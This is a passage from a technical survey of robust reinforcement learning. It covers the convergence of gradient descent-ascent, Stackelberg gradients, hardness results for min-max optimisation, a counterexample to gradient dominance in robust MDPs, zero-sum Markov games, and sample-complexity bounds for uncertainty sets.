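In *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) prove that this pattern holds in a more general game that includes this one as a special case, with the sign reversed because their leader minimises. Suppose both gradients are zero at a point, and neither the adversary's curvature matrix nor the learner's response-adjusted one is singular there. Then the point is a strict local Stackelberg point if and only if there is a finite threshold τ\* such that GDA is stable there for every τ above τ\*. Jin and colleagues had proved the corresponding result only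 for τ going to infinity. At a strict local Nash point, GDA is stable for every positive τ.

The proof shows that as τ grows, the rates of convergence separate into a slow group, which approaches the response-adjusted curvature of the learner's problem, and a fast group, which approaches τ times the adversary's curvature. In the example, the slow rate approaches 2, the rate at which gradient ascent on −θ² would converge.

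Fiez and Ratliff also prove that GDA can converge to a false solution. Reversing the sign of the example gives J = −θ² − 2θψ − ψ²/2. At the origin, the return is now at a local maximum in ψ, and the adversary could lower it without limit by moving. GDA still converges to the origin whenever τ is below 2, so convergence in training is not evidence of a robust policy. Above τ = 2 the origin becomes unstable, and Fiez and Ratliff show that the same happens to every such false solution at some finite τ.

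*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) proves that a ratio τ above the condition number κ = L/μ is enough for local convergence, and that for some games no smaller ratio is enough. Here L bounds the second derivatives of J near the point, and μ is the adversary's smallest curvature. In the example, L = 2 and μ = 1, so the threshold is again 2. Once τ is at least 2κ, the number of steps the paper's bound requires grows in proportion to τ, so overshooting the threshold slows training.

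An adversary whose return is a thousand times more sensitive in one direction than in another may thus need to learn a thousand times faster than the learner. In practice, a smaller difference is often enough. Li and colleagues trained image generators against networks that learned to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. They used a step size of 0.001 for both players and got good images. This suggests that the hard cases are not typical of image generation, but it is weak evidence about robots.

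All these guarantees are local, so GDA must start close enough to the solution. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that the required neighbourhood "could be arbitrarily small", and they note that their results do not rule out cycles elsewhere. Their formula for τ\* uses the second derivatives at the solution, so nobody can evaluate it before finding the solution.

The requirement of a nonsingular curvature matrix is also a problem for neural adversaries. In a network of rectified linear units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the return is flat in that direction. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) extends the analysis to singular matrices and proves that GDA avoids some local Stackelberg points of this kind, even with a fast adversary. In the game J = xy, where the return has no curvature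 in the adversary's variable, GDA does not converge for any ratio of learning rates.

### Anticipating the adversary's response

Instead of speeding up the adversary, the learner can predict its response. Let r(θ) be the adversary's local best response, which satisfies ∇ψJ(θ,r(θ)) = 0. The implicit function theorem guarantees that r exists and is smooth near any point where the adversary's curvature matrix is nonsingular. Differentiating the equation with respect to θ gives

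$$\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}J+\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}J\;Dr=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Dr=-(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}J)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}J .$$

By the chain rule, the learner's total derivative is then

$$\nabla_\theta J-\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}J\,(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}J)^{-1}\,\nabla_\psi J .$$

This is the Stackelberg gradient of Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff. In the example it equals 2θ + 2ψ − 2(2θ + ψ) = −2θ. The adversary's parameter ψ cancels, so the learner moves directly toward the origin for any value of ψ.

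If the adversary is at its best response, ∇ψJ is zero and the correction vanishes, in agreement with Danskin's theorem. In a zero-sum game, the correction therefore matters only when the adversary is not at its best response. If the adversary is a small distance e away, the error is of order e in the ordinary gradient but only of order e² in the Stackelberg gradient. Because of this cancellation, Fiez and colleagues prove that the method's only stable resting points in zero-sum games are local Stackelberg points.

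In a general-sum game, the correction can be nonzero even at the adversary's exact best response. The two derivatives that determine r then come from the adversary's own objective, and the learner's return may have a nonzero derivative with respect to ψ. In a simple Stackelberg market, two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, sell at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂ and have no costs. At q₁ = q₂ = 4, each earns 16 and neither gains by changing its quantity alone. But the second firm's best response is (12 − q₁)/2, so it cuts half a unit for every unit the first firm, the leader, adds. At these quantities, the ordinary derivative of the leader's profit is 0 and the total derivative is 2. By following the total derivative, the leader reaches a quantity of 6 and a profit of 18.

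Looking ahead in this way requires second derivatives. A policy network with 100,000 parameters has a curvature matrix with 10 billion entries, which takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The learner must also solve a linear system with that matrix. Huang and colleagues, whose RRL-Stack method uses the Stackelberg gradient, name conjugate gradient and minimal residual methods as ways to approximate the solution. These methods need only matrix-vector products, which software can compute without storing the matrix.

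Huang and colleagues also add λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, to the curvature matrix before inverting it, so that an estimate from sampled trajectories can't be singular. A large λ reduces the correction to a prediction of the adversary's next small gradient step, and an even larger λ leaves only the ordinary policy gradient. Increasing λ can therefore lose some of the stability that justified the extra computation. In the example, λ = 1 still gives convergence at every ratio τ, but λ = 3 requires τ above 1, and an infinite λ brings back the threshold of 2.

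Unrolling is another approximation. The adversary takes k gradient steps while θ is held fixed, and the learner then differentiates the final return with respect to θ, including the effect of θ on those steps. Suppose the adversary in the example starts from ψ = 0 each time, with a learning rate of 0.1. The learner's gradient points towards the origin after four adversary steps if the learner differentiates through them, but only after seven if it treats the final ψ as a constant.

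Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in MAGICS. They train the robot's controller and its adversary by GDA, with faster updates for the adversary, and use the Stackelberg gradient only for the network that estimates their returns.

### Rates when the adversary's problem is tractable

A guarantee from any starting point requires some assumptions about the problem's structure, since without them even a stationary point can be hard to find. Papers usually assume that the adversary's problem is convex in ψ, or concave if the adversary maximises, as in most of the literature. The learner's problem need only be smooth. The aim is then to find a policy, not necessarily close to the best one, at which the gradient of the worst-case return φ, or of a smoothed version if φ has kinks, has norm at most ε.

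Lin and colleagues gave the first bounds on the number of gradient evaluations that GDA with a faster adversary needs for this. If the adversary's objective has curvature of at least μ everywhere, a step-size ratio of order κ² suffices. If the objective is convex but may be flat in places, as when J is linear in ψ, the bounds are much larger.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition is weaker than a positive lower bound on curvature. It requires

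$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\psi J(\theta,\psi)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(J(\theta,\psi)-\varphi(\theta)\big),$$

so the gradient can be small only where the return is close to its minimum. The function ψ² + 3 sin²ψ satisfies it without being convex. An adversary with this property may have several best responses, but gradient descent cannot trap it at a bad one.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) settled how well GDA can do under the PŁ condition. The table gives the bounds in gradient evaluations, omitting constants and logarithms. For noisy gradients, it shows only the term that dominates when ε is small.

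| Adversary's problem | Method | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature at least μ | GDA | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |
| Convex, bounded set | GDA | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |
| PŁ | GDA | κ²/ε² | κ⁴/ε⁴ |
| PŁ | Smoothed alternating GDA | κ/ε² | κ²/ε⁴ |

Halving ε multiplies the number of gradient evaluations noisy GDA needs by 16 in the first and third rows, and by 256 in the second. Ha proved that the third row is exact up to constants, so no choice of a fixed ratio and non-increasing step sizes can improve on it. Yang and coauthors' smoothed alternating GDA (2022) also pulls the learner towards a slowly moving average of its past parameters. At κ = 100, its bound for noisy gradients is lower by a factor of 10,000. For exact gradients, Pan and Li proved in 2026 that no method using only first derivatives can improve on smoothed alternating GDA's dependence on κ and ε.

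GDA fails to match this for different reasons at low and high ratios. For low ratios, Ha builds a game from two copies of J = xy. A penalty on the adversary's parameters would normally damp the circling, so Ha gives the adversary extra parameters and a nonlinear term that sustain it while still satisfying the PŁ condition. The worst-case return in this game is −‖θ‖²/2, so plain gradient ascent on it would lead straight to the best policy, θ = 0. GDA with equal, sufficiently small steps can instead cycle forever, staying at least 1/2 away from that policy. Rescaling the game gives the same failure for every ratio below a constant multiple of κ².

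At higher ratios, the learner progresses slowly because its steps are small. Noise in the adversary's gradient also pushes the learner off course, and the resulting error takes about τ/κ² times as long to remove as to build up. The best fixed ratio is therefore of order κ², far above the κ that Li and colleagues found sufficient close to a solution.

Ha's theorem does not cover step sizes that rise and fall during training, which might do better. It also leaves open whether GDA faces similar limits when the adversary's problem is convex. Momentum methods reduce the dependence on ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³, but they need stronger assumptions, such as a smooth gradient for every sample or access to second derivatives.

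## Global convergence: hardness results and the structure that avoids them

The convergence theorems for gradient methods apply near a solution, or when the adversary's problem is tractable. Training neural networks for both the policy and the adversary usually meets neither condition. In 2026, several papers proved that without such conditions, no method can efficiently find even a stationary point of every smooth game. But robust learning problems have more structure than smooth games in general. In an ordinary MDP, gradient ascent can find the best policy even though the return is not concave, and some robust MDPs and zero-sum games share the property that makes this possible. Others lack that property, although a 2023 theorem appeared to cover them.

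### Stationary points and PPAD

Let the learner's parameters θ and the adversary's parameters ψ each range over a fixed box. A pair (θ,ψ) is an ε-approximate first-order stationary point if

$$\nabla_\theta J\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_\psi J\cdot(\psi-\psi')\le\varepsilon$$

for all permitted θ′ and ψ′. Judging by its own gradient, neither player can gain more than ε by moving anywhere in its box.

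This is a weak target, because a false solution of GDA meets it even if the adversary is at a local maximum of the return. But every smooth game has at least one stationary point. A GDA step that stops at the edges of the boxes maps the boxes continuously into themselves, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is stationary.

PPAD is a class of search problems that, like this one, always have a solution. The standard example is a network of 2ᴺ points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into and one out of each point. A short program computes each point's neighbours. Given one point that has an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. One must exist, because the path from the given point cannot go on forever or run back into itself. Following the arrows will find one, but with N = 100 this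 could take about 10³⁰ steps, and nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

PPAD contains every problem that translates efficiently into this one, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player general-sum game. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

### From coupled constraints to two variables

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard under coupled constraints, where one player's permitted choices depend on the other's. Their construction used the coupling to keep the two players' choices close. The same proof works when the adversary's problem is convex, a case that gradient methods solve in polynomially many steps if each player has its own constraints, so the hardness came from the coupling. In robust learning, the learner's network parameters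 rarely limit the adversary's, so the usual case, with separate constraints, remained open.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved hardness without the coupling in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026). Hardness proofs for general-sum games often give one player a reason to imitate the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because when one player gains by imitating, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode a logical circuit in the return. Each point of the circuit has a group of variables for each player, and its value is 1 if the two groups are far apart and 0 if they are close. At a stationary point, either every gate works correctly, which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or some gate fails and its failure gives a solution to another.

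This result rules out efficient algorithms only if PPAD contains problems that no efficient algorithm solves, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a bound without that assumption. The bound is on the number of queries, each of which returns the value of J or its gradient at one point. For d variables per player, some games require a number of queries that grows exponentially with d, even when ε shrinks only polynomially and computation between queries is unlimited. In the worst case, therefore, any gradient method needs exponentially many queries, as does an exhaustive search over a fine grid.

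The returns in those proofs are complicated functions, but the problem can be hard for simple ones too. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (June 2026), shows that it is PPAD-hard even when J is a sum of linear terms and products of two different variables, with each variable in at most three terms. Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan obtained similar results at the same time. The circling game J = xy has this form but is easy, because its only product pairs a learner's variable with an adversary's. Hard cases also need products of variables that belong to the same player. The linear-quadratic game does not contradict these results, because its cost is quadratic in the states and actions but not in the policy parameters.

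As a direct consequence, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games between two teams of two players each, where the teams' interests are exactly opposed and teammates can't coordinate a change of plan.

Even with one variable per player, the problem remains hard at high accuracy. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries to find an ε-approximate fixed point of GDA. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies this lower bound by about 3.2. They also show that the problem is CLS-hard when the algorithm can inspect the program that computes J. CLS is a part of PPAD that probably also contains problems without efficient algorithms. However, a grid over two variables needs only about 1/ε² points, so moderate accuracy takes little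 computation in such small games.

### Why GDA has no potential

Finding a stationary point of a nonconvex function is much easier than finding its global minimum. Suppose f takes values between 0 and 1, and its gradient never changes by more than the distance moved. A gradient step with step size 1 then lowers f by at least half the squared length of the gradient. As long as that length exceeds ε, each step lowers f by more than ε²/2, so there can be at most 2/ε² such steps. For ε = 0.01 this is 20,000 steps, however many variables f has. Here f acts as a potential, a bounded quantity that every step improves.

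In GDA, the learner's steps raise J and the adversary's steps lower it. As the players circle the equilibrium of J = xy at a distance of 1, J rises to 1/2 and falls to −1/2 twice per loop, so its value doesn't measure progress. The worst-case return φ would be a better potential function, but computing it requires solving the adversary's problem, which may be intractable. When that problem is convex, an algorithm can track φ closely enough to achieve the polynomial rates found in such cases.

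Another efficiently computable potential is unlikely to fill the gap in general. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem implies that if GDA always had one, every problem in PPAD would too, and theorists generally believe this is false.

### The limits of the hardness results

All these theorems concern algorithms that must work for every smooth function of a given kind. Their proofs use hard examples built from circuits and fixed-point problems, not from robots or MDPs. In Shapley's stochastic games, the return is neither concave in the learner's policy nor convex in the adversary's, yet value iteration uses the games' structure to shrink the error by a factor of γ in every round.

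The hardness results rule out a general theorem that GDA, or any method that uses only values and gradients, efficiently finds stationary points whenever the return is smooth. Neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so some training problems may contain the hard cases. A useful guarantee must therefore assume more than smoothness. It should also ensure that the stationary points are good policies, as they are in ordinary MDPs.

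### Gradient dominance in ordinary MDPs

Suppose there is no adversary, and the learner's parameters are the action probabilities π(a|s) themselves, stored in a table. The return is still not concave in π, because an action's value depends on what the policy does later. Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan nevertheless proved that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;D\,\max_{\pi'}\;\nabla J(\pi)\cdot(\pi'-\pi),\qquad D=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s)},$$

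where π\* is an optimal policy and μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. This property is called gradient dominance. If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left, and every stationary policy is optimal.

The proof uses the fact that if π is not optimal, some state has an action that is better than the policy's average choice there. Shifting probability towards that action raises the return at a rate proportional to how often π visits the state. This rate could be almost zero for a state that π hardly ever reaches, which would make a bad policy look stationary. A positive starting probability in every state prevents this, because every policy then visits each state at least sometimes.

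For ten equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, D is 100. If the gradient predicts a gain of at most 0.01 from any change of policy, the return is within 1 of the best possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 10. For a robot that always starts upright, most states have a starting probability of zero, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### A refuted guarantee for robust MDPs

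Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, extended this reasoning to an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities. In their algorithm, an inner loop finds a kernel within a tolerance of the worst case for the current policy, and an outer loop takes one gradient step against that kernel. The tolerance shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each outer step, so early steps need little computation.

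The worst-case cost can have kinks where two kernels are equally bad, so researchers applied gradient dominance to a smoothed version of it. They concluded that the method comes within ε of the best policy in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, for any closed uncertainty set, rectangular or not. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) made a similar claim for policies with the softmax parameterisation that many practical systems use.

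*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) disproves the claim with a counterexample that has three states, two actions and two kernels. The table gives the next state in each case.

| Current state | First kernel, action 1 | First kernel, action 2 | Second kernel, action 1 | Second kernel, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | C | B | A |
| B | A | B | B | C |
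| C | B | B | A | A |

The learner minimises cost, and incurs a cost of 1 every time it leaves C. It starts in A or B with probability 0.45 each and in C with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The adversary picks one kernel for the whole run.

A learner that always takes action 1 never enters C. It incurs a cost only if it starts there, so its expected cost is 0.1, and no policy can do better under either kernel. A learner that always takes action 2 enters C once from one of the other two states, then leaves and stays out, so its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 under both kernels.

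Suppose this second learner begins to try action 1, with a small probability x in A and y in B. Under the first kernel, action 1 in A delays the visit to C, which saves a little because of discounting. In B, it takes the learner out of safety and back to A, from where action 2 leads to C. To first order, the cost changes by

$$-0.04x+7.33y\ \text{ under the first kernel},\qquad 7.33x-0.04y\ \text{ under the second.}$$

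The larger of these is positive for any small x and y that are not both zero. Always taking action 2 is therefore a strict local minimum of the worst-case cost, although its cost is about five times that of the best policy. Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient descent started at this policy with a small step size η never moves any action probability by more than 3η. The barrier is also high, since a policy that takes both actions with equal probability in A and B has a cost of about 1.94.

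Action 1 is optimal under both kernels, so they conflict only in which path gradient descent can take to reach the optimal policy. If the first kernel were the only one, gradient descent could switch to action 1 in A, leave B unchanged and reach a cost of 0.1. Under the second kernel, that policy passes through C on every third step and has a cost of about 3.2.

At the local minimum, the two kernels are equally bad, and the slope of the worst-case cost can be any weighted average of their two gradients. Some of these averages give no direction of improvement, although each gradient alone does. Kitamura and several colleagues had themselves overlooked this in a 2025 paper, treating the best single gradient and the best average as interchangeable. Wang, Ho and Petrik made a different mistake. One line of their proof bounds a policy's excess cost by a quantity that can't be positive when costs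 are nonnegative, which would mean that every policy considered at that step is optimal.

Li had published a similar trap in November 2025. The learner moves twice, the adversary chooses between two kernels, and the worst-case cost has a strict local minimum of 0, while the best policy achieves −1.

Wang, Ho and Petrik solved 50 random MDPs of each kind with their method, and the error relative to robust value iteration fell to zero. These experiments could not have exposed the problem because their uncertainty sets were all rectangular, whereas the kernels in the counterexamples link the adversary's choices in different states. If the adversary could choose separately in A, B and C, always taking action 2 would cost about 4.79, and trying action 1 in either A or B would lower that cost, so the trap would disappear.

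A similar difficulty can arise when the adversary distorts what the policy observes. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training against the strongest such adversary creates deceptive stationary points. It also proves that removing a single policy can split the set of robust policies into disconnected parts, so a learner that has to stay robust might need to pass through that one policy to get from one part to another.

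### How far the hardness extends

A better algorithm might escape local minima, but not efficiently in every case. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard when the adversary chooses from a finite list of kernels. For γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted cost lies between 0 and 10, and coming within 3.6 of the best worst-case cost is NP-hard. This result is stronger than Li's hardness theorem, which concerned the exact optimum. As in Li's constructions, the hard part is finding a policy, not evaluating one.

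Their second hardness result concerns policies that must satisfy several constraints at once. For example, a robot may have to keep its energy use, wear and collision risk below separate thresholds, whatever the adversary does. Deciding whether any memoryless policy satisfies all such constraints is NP-hard, even if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. This kind of uncertainty set is easy to handle with one cost function, but with several, the worst kernel for energy may differ from the worst kernel for collisions, so the problem no longer reduces to one adversary with a single objective.

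### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues identify two conditions, either of which is enough for gradient dominance if every state has a positive starting probability.

The first condition is that each policy has only one worst-case kernel, which makes ties between different cost functions harmless. This holds when the transition probabilities are known and only the costs are uncertain. A designer can also enforce it by penalizing the adversary for moving away from an estimated kernel, much as the linear-quadratic game penalizes disturbances. With a convex uncertainty set and a large enough penalty, the worst-case kernel is unique even without rectangularity, but the resulting policy is then robust only against an adversary subject to this penalty.

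Requiring every policy to have a unique worst kernel does not help when the kernels form a finite list. Li proves that the worst kernel must then be the same for all policies, because otherwise a gradual change from one policy to another would reach a policy for which two kernels tie as worst. With the same worst kernel for every policy, the robust problem reduces to an ordinary MDP.

The second condition allows ties between kernels but requires one of the tied kernels to be at least as bad as the others for every action in every state. An action that improves on the policy under this kernel then improves on it under all of them, so the conflict in the counterexample can't occur. The condition holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets, and Kitamura and colleagues extend it to sets of kernels whose rows are mixtures of a few shared distributions, each chosen separately.

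| What the adversary may choose | Does gradient dominance hold? |
|---|---|
| Costs only | Yes |
| Transition probabilities for each state and action separately | Yes |
| A few distributions shared by all rows, each chosen separately | Yes |
| A kernel, with a penalty that makes the worst one unique | Yes |
| Transition probabilities for each state separately | Open |
| One kernel from a finite list | Not in general |

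Under either condition, the original rate of 1/ε⁴ holds again, compared with 1/ε for an ordinary MDP. This result shows what is possible in principle rather than in practice, because the bound on the number of steps contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9.

The s-rectangular case is still open. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that gradient dominance holds in this case, and they give s-rectangular examples that have it without meeting either condition. Li had earlier suggested a route to a proof for convex sets, without working it out in full. The idea is to shrink the uncertainty set slightly so that it has no flat sides, which should make the worst kernel unique, and then let the shrinkage go to zero. The open question matters little for small problems, which robust value iteration already solves if the set is convex and closed,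 as Grand-Clément shows, but it matters more for methods that only have access to gradients.

### Zero-sum Markov games

In a zero-sum Markov game, which Shapley introduced as a stochastic game, the adversary also chooses separately at each state, but it must learn its own policy. If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP, so gradient dominance holds for each player separately. A pair of policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium if neither player can improve to first order. Finding such a pair is still harder than gradient ascent on a single function, because each player's problem changes whenever the other updates its policy.

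Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that policy gradients can nevertheless find an equilibrium from any starting point. In their setting, each player observes only the states, the rewards and its own actions, and updates its policy after every episode. Both players occasionally take random actions to keep the gradient estimates from becoming too noisy.

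The learning rates have to differ greatly. For a target accuracy of ε, the slower player's rate is of order ε¹⁰·⁵ and the faster player's is of order ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, the ratio between them is about 30,000, ignoring constants. The faster player then stays close to a best response, so the slower one in effect follows the gradient of its worst-case return. This makes the slower player a Stackelberg leader. The guarantee covers only the leader, so it applies to a robust policy only if the learner is the slower player.

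The number of episodes grows polynomially with 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to minimize the exponents, so their rates are a poor guide to practical settings. Li also found that the proof needs repair because its argument about the worst-case return assumes a unique best response, which the adversary may not have. Li fixes this by slightly shrinking the adversary's set of policies, as in the s-rectangular case.

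The theorem also covers only an average over training. If the designer picks one of the learner's past policies at random, its expected worst-case return is within ε of the best, but the last policy could still be bad. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether the last policy converges. They tried the extragradient method, in which both players take a trial step, then move from their original positions using the gradients at the trial positions. With equal learning rates, it converged in their experiments, even in games where the standard condition for proving convergence fails.

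Other algorithms now have guarantees for the players' current policies. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, measures the distance from equilibrium by how much the two players together could gain by deviating from the current pair. After t steps of play, this gap is at most of order t^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes about 16 times as much data. Halving the best earlier bound that covered every step of training took more than 500 times as much data. For two older methods the factor was about 256, and their guarantees applied only to the final policy of a batched or nested procedure.

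Zhang's algorithm follows Shapley in dividing the game into one small game per state, with estimates in place of the unknown values of the next states. If those estimates changed after every step, the game at a rarely visited state could change many times before the players returned to it. The algorithm therefore holds the estimates fixed until the players have visited every state, while a separate, faster average collects the new data. It then moves the estimates by a small, capped amount.

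This assumption requires the expected time to get from any state to any other to stay below some limit, whatever policies the players use. A robot that can't stand up after a fall violates it, and so does a shop that can't restock.

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for problems like the shop's by using a different feature. In each period, the adversary sees the remaining stock and chooses which type of customer arrives, and the firm sees the customer before deciding what to offer. The firm's update for each customer type therefore doesn't depend on how likely the adversary was to send it. Over a fixed number of periods, errors in the adversary's policy affect the firm only through the value of later periods, which prevents the two players from cycling indefinitely.

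In a modified game that gives both players a bonus for randomising, the current pair of policies provably approaches the equilibrium at a geometric rate, down to an error floor set by the accuracy of the value estimates and policy updates. On small instances of two problems, choosing which products to offer and deciding which orders to accept, the learned policies achieved 99.90% and 99.93% of the exact robust optimum, compared with 93.5% and 75.0% for standard rules.

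The theorem covers policies stored as tables. For problems with ten products or resources, Wang, Li and colleagues instead used neural networks and tested them against separately trained adversaries. The firm's revenue against such an adversary is only an upper bound on the revenue its policy guarantees, because a stronger adversary might reduce revenue further.

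## How many samples worst-case learning needs

Planning methods such as robust value iteration start from a known nominal kernel, the centre of the uncertainty set. A learner usually has to estimate that kernel from observed transitions. Its sample complexity is the number of transitions it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best. Linear systems with quadratic costs have their own bounds. When the states and actions are finite, robustness can cut the number to a fifth, multiply it many times over, or make the goal impossible with any amount of data. This effect depends on the shape of the uncertainty set and on how the learner gets its data.

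### Data from one system, a guarantee for another

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a learner can get data. With a generative model, the learner can choose any state and action and sample the next state any number of times. With a fixed dataset, it has only the transitions collected under some earlier policy. With live interaction, it must reach a state by acting from the start of an episode before it can observe anything there.

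A robot simulator is a generative model if it can place the robot in any posture, including halfway through a fall. If it can only run walks that begin upright, the learner is in the live setting, even though no physical robot is involved.

In all three settings the data come from the nominal system, the only one the learner can sample. The worst kernel is the solution of a minimisation that depends on the policy, and it may describe a floor or a motor that does not exist. The learner therefore estimates the nominal probabilities and computes the worst case from them, for instance with the one-dimensional search for KL sets. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the simplest version of this method, which draws the same number of samples for every state and action, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal kernel,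 and runs robust value iteration. The number of samples needed then depends on how the adversary's minimisation affects errors in the frequencies.

### Four problems compared

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so that returns lie between 0 and 10, and let ε = 0.1. The uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular with δ = 0.5. Besides total variation and KL, the table includes the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each probability:

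$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\Big(1-\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\Big)^2 .$$

For KL sets, the number of samples needed also depends on q, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal kernel. All figures are samples per state-action pair from a generative model, omitting constants and logarithms. The KL formula is the simplified form that applies at these values.

| Uncertainty set | Samples that suffice | At the values above | Lower bound, as a multiple of ordinary learning |
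|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 100,000 | 1 |
| Total variation | 1/((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, δ) ε²) | 20,000 | 0.2 |
| Chi-squared | (1 + δ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 1.5 million | 1 |
| KL, q = 0.1 | (1 + √δ/q + √δ/(1 − γ))/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1.5 million | 8 |
| KL, q = 0.01 | the same | 7.9 million | 8 |

The first three rows come from Shi and colleagues, and the KL rows from Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. The ratios between rows are more informative than the values in the third column, which are unsuitable for planning an experiment because the missing constants may be large. The lower bounds hold only for small errors, below about 0.005 for total variation and 0.003 for KL at these settings, but every formula in the table grows as 1/ε², so the ratios are the same for any ε.

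For chi-squared sets, the lower bound at γ = 0.9 is no higher than for ordinary learning, so the table doesn't show whether the extra samples are necessary. At γ = 0.99, the lower bound is about ten times the ordinary one, so this kind of robustness provably requires more data for tasks with a long horizon.

If an action succeeds with estimated probability 0.9, an adversary with δ = 0.5 can lower this probability by 0.5 under total variation, about 0.40 under KL and about 0.21 under chi-squared. The adversary is strongest under total variation in this example, and learning under total variation needs the fewest samples.

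### Why total variation is cheaper

Let D be the difference between the worst-case returns from the best and the worst starting state. A learner in the best state earns at most 1 before the adversary acts. The adversary can then send at least δ of the probability to the worst state, so only a share of 1 − δ can keep the advantage. This gives

$$D\;\le\;1+\gamma(1-\delta)D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

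which is about 1.8 at the values above. Without an adversary, D could be as large as 10. Shi and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound, roughly 1/δ, and show that the number of samples grows in proportion to this range. A range of 10 gives the 100,000 samples of ordinary learning, and a range of 2 gives 20,000.

The adversary makes learning easier by making the states more alike. If half the probability may go to the worst state at every step, the robot's current state matters less, and errors in the estimated kernel have less effect. An error of 0.1 is also a looser target here, since it is about 5% of the range instead of 1%. As δ approaches 1, the adversary can send the learner anywhere. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that no samples are needed at δ = 1, because the uncertainty set contains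 every kernel whatever the nominal one is. The saving in samples comes with a weaker guarantee, and would be a poor reason to choose a large δ.

### Why rare transitions matter for the other sets

Suppose a step leads to a fall with probability 1%, and the learner estimates 0.5%. Under total variation with δ = 0.5, the true worst-case probability of falling is 51% and the estimated one is 50.5%, so the error is still 0.5 percentage points.

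Under the chi-squared divergence, the adversary can raise a small probability p by about √(δp). The adversary can raise 1% to 8.0% and 0.5% to 5.5%, so an error of half a percentage point in p becomes an error of 2.5 points in the worst-case probability. Under KL, the same two probabilities can rise to about 22% and 18%. Both divergences limit relative changes, but a small probability can grow by a large factor before reaching the limit.

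The worst error occurs when the data contain no falls. If a fall has a 1% chance, a learner that draws 100 samples sees none with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It then estimates the chance of a fall as zero, and an adversary under a KL constraint cannot raise it. The learner therefore computes a worst case of 0% when the true one is 22%. The KL bounds depend on q because of this error.

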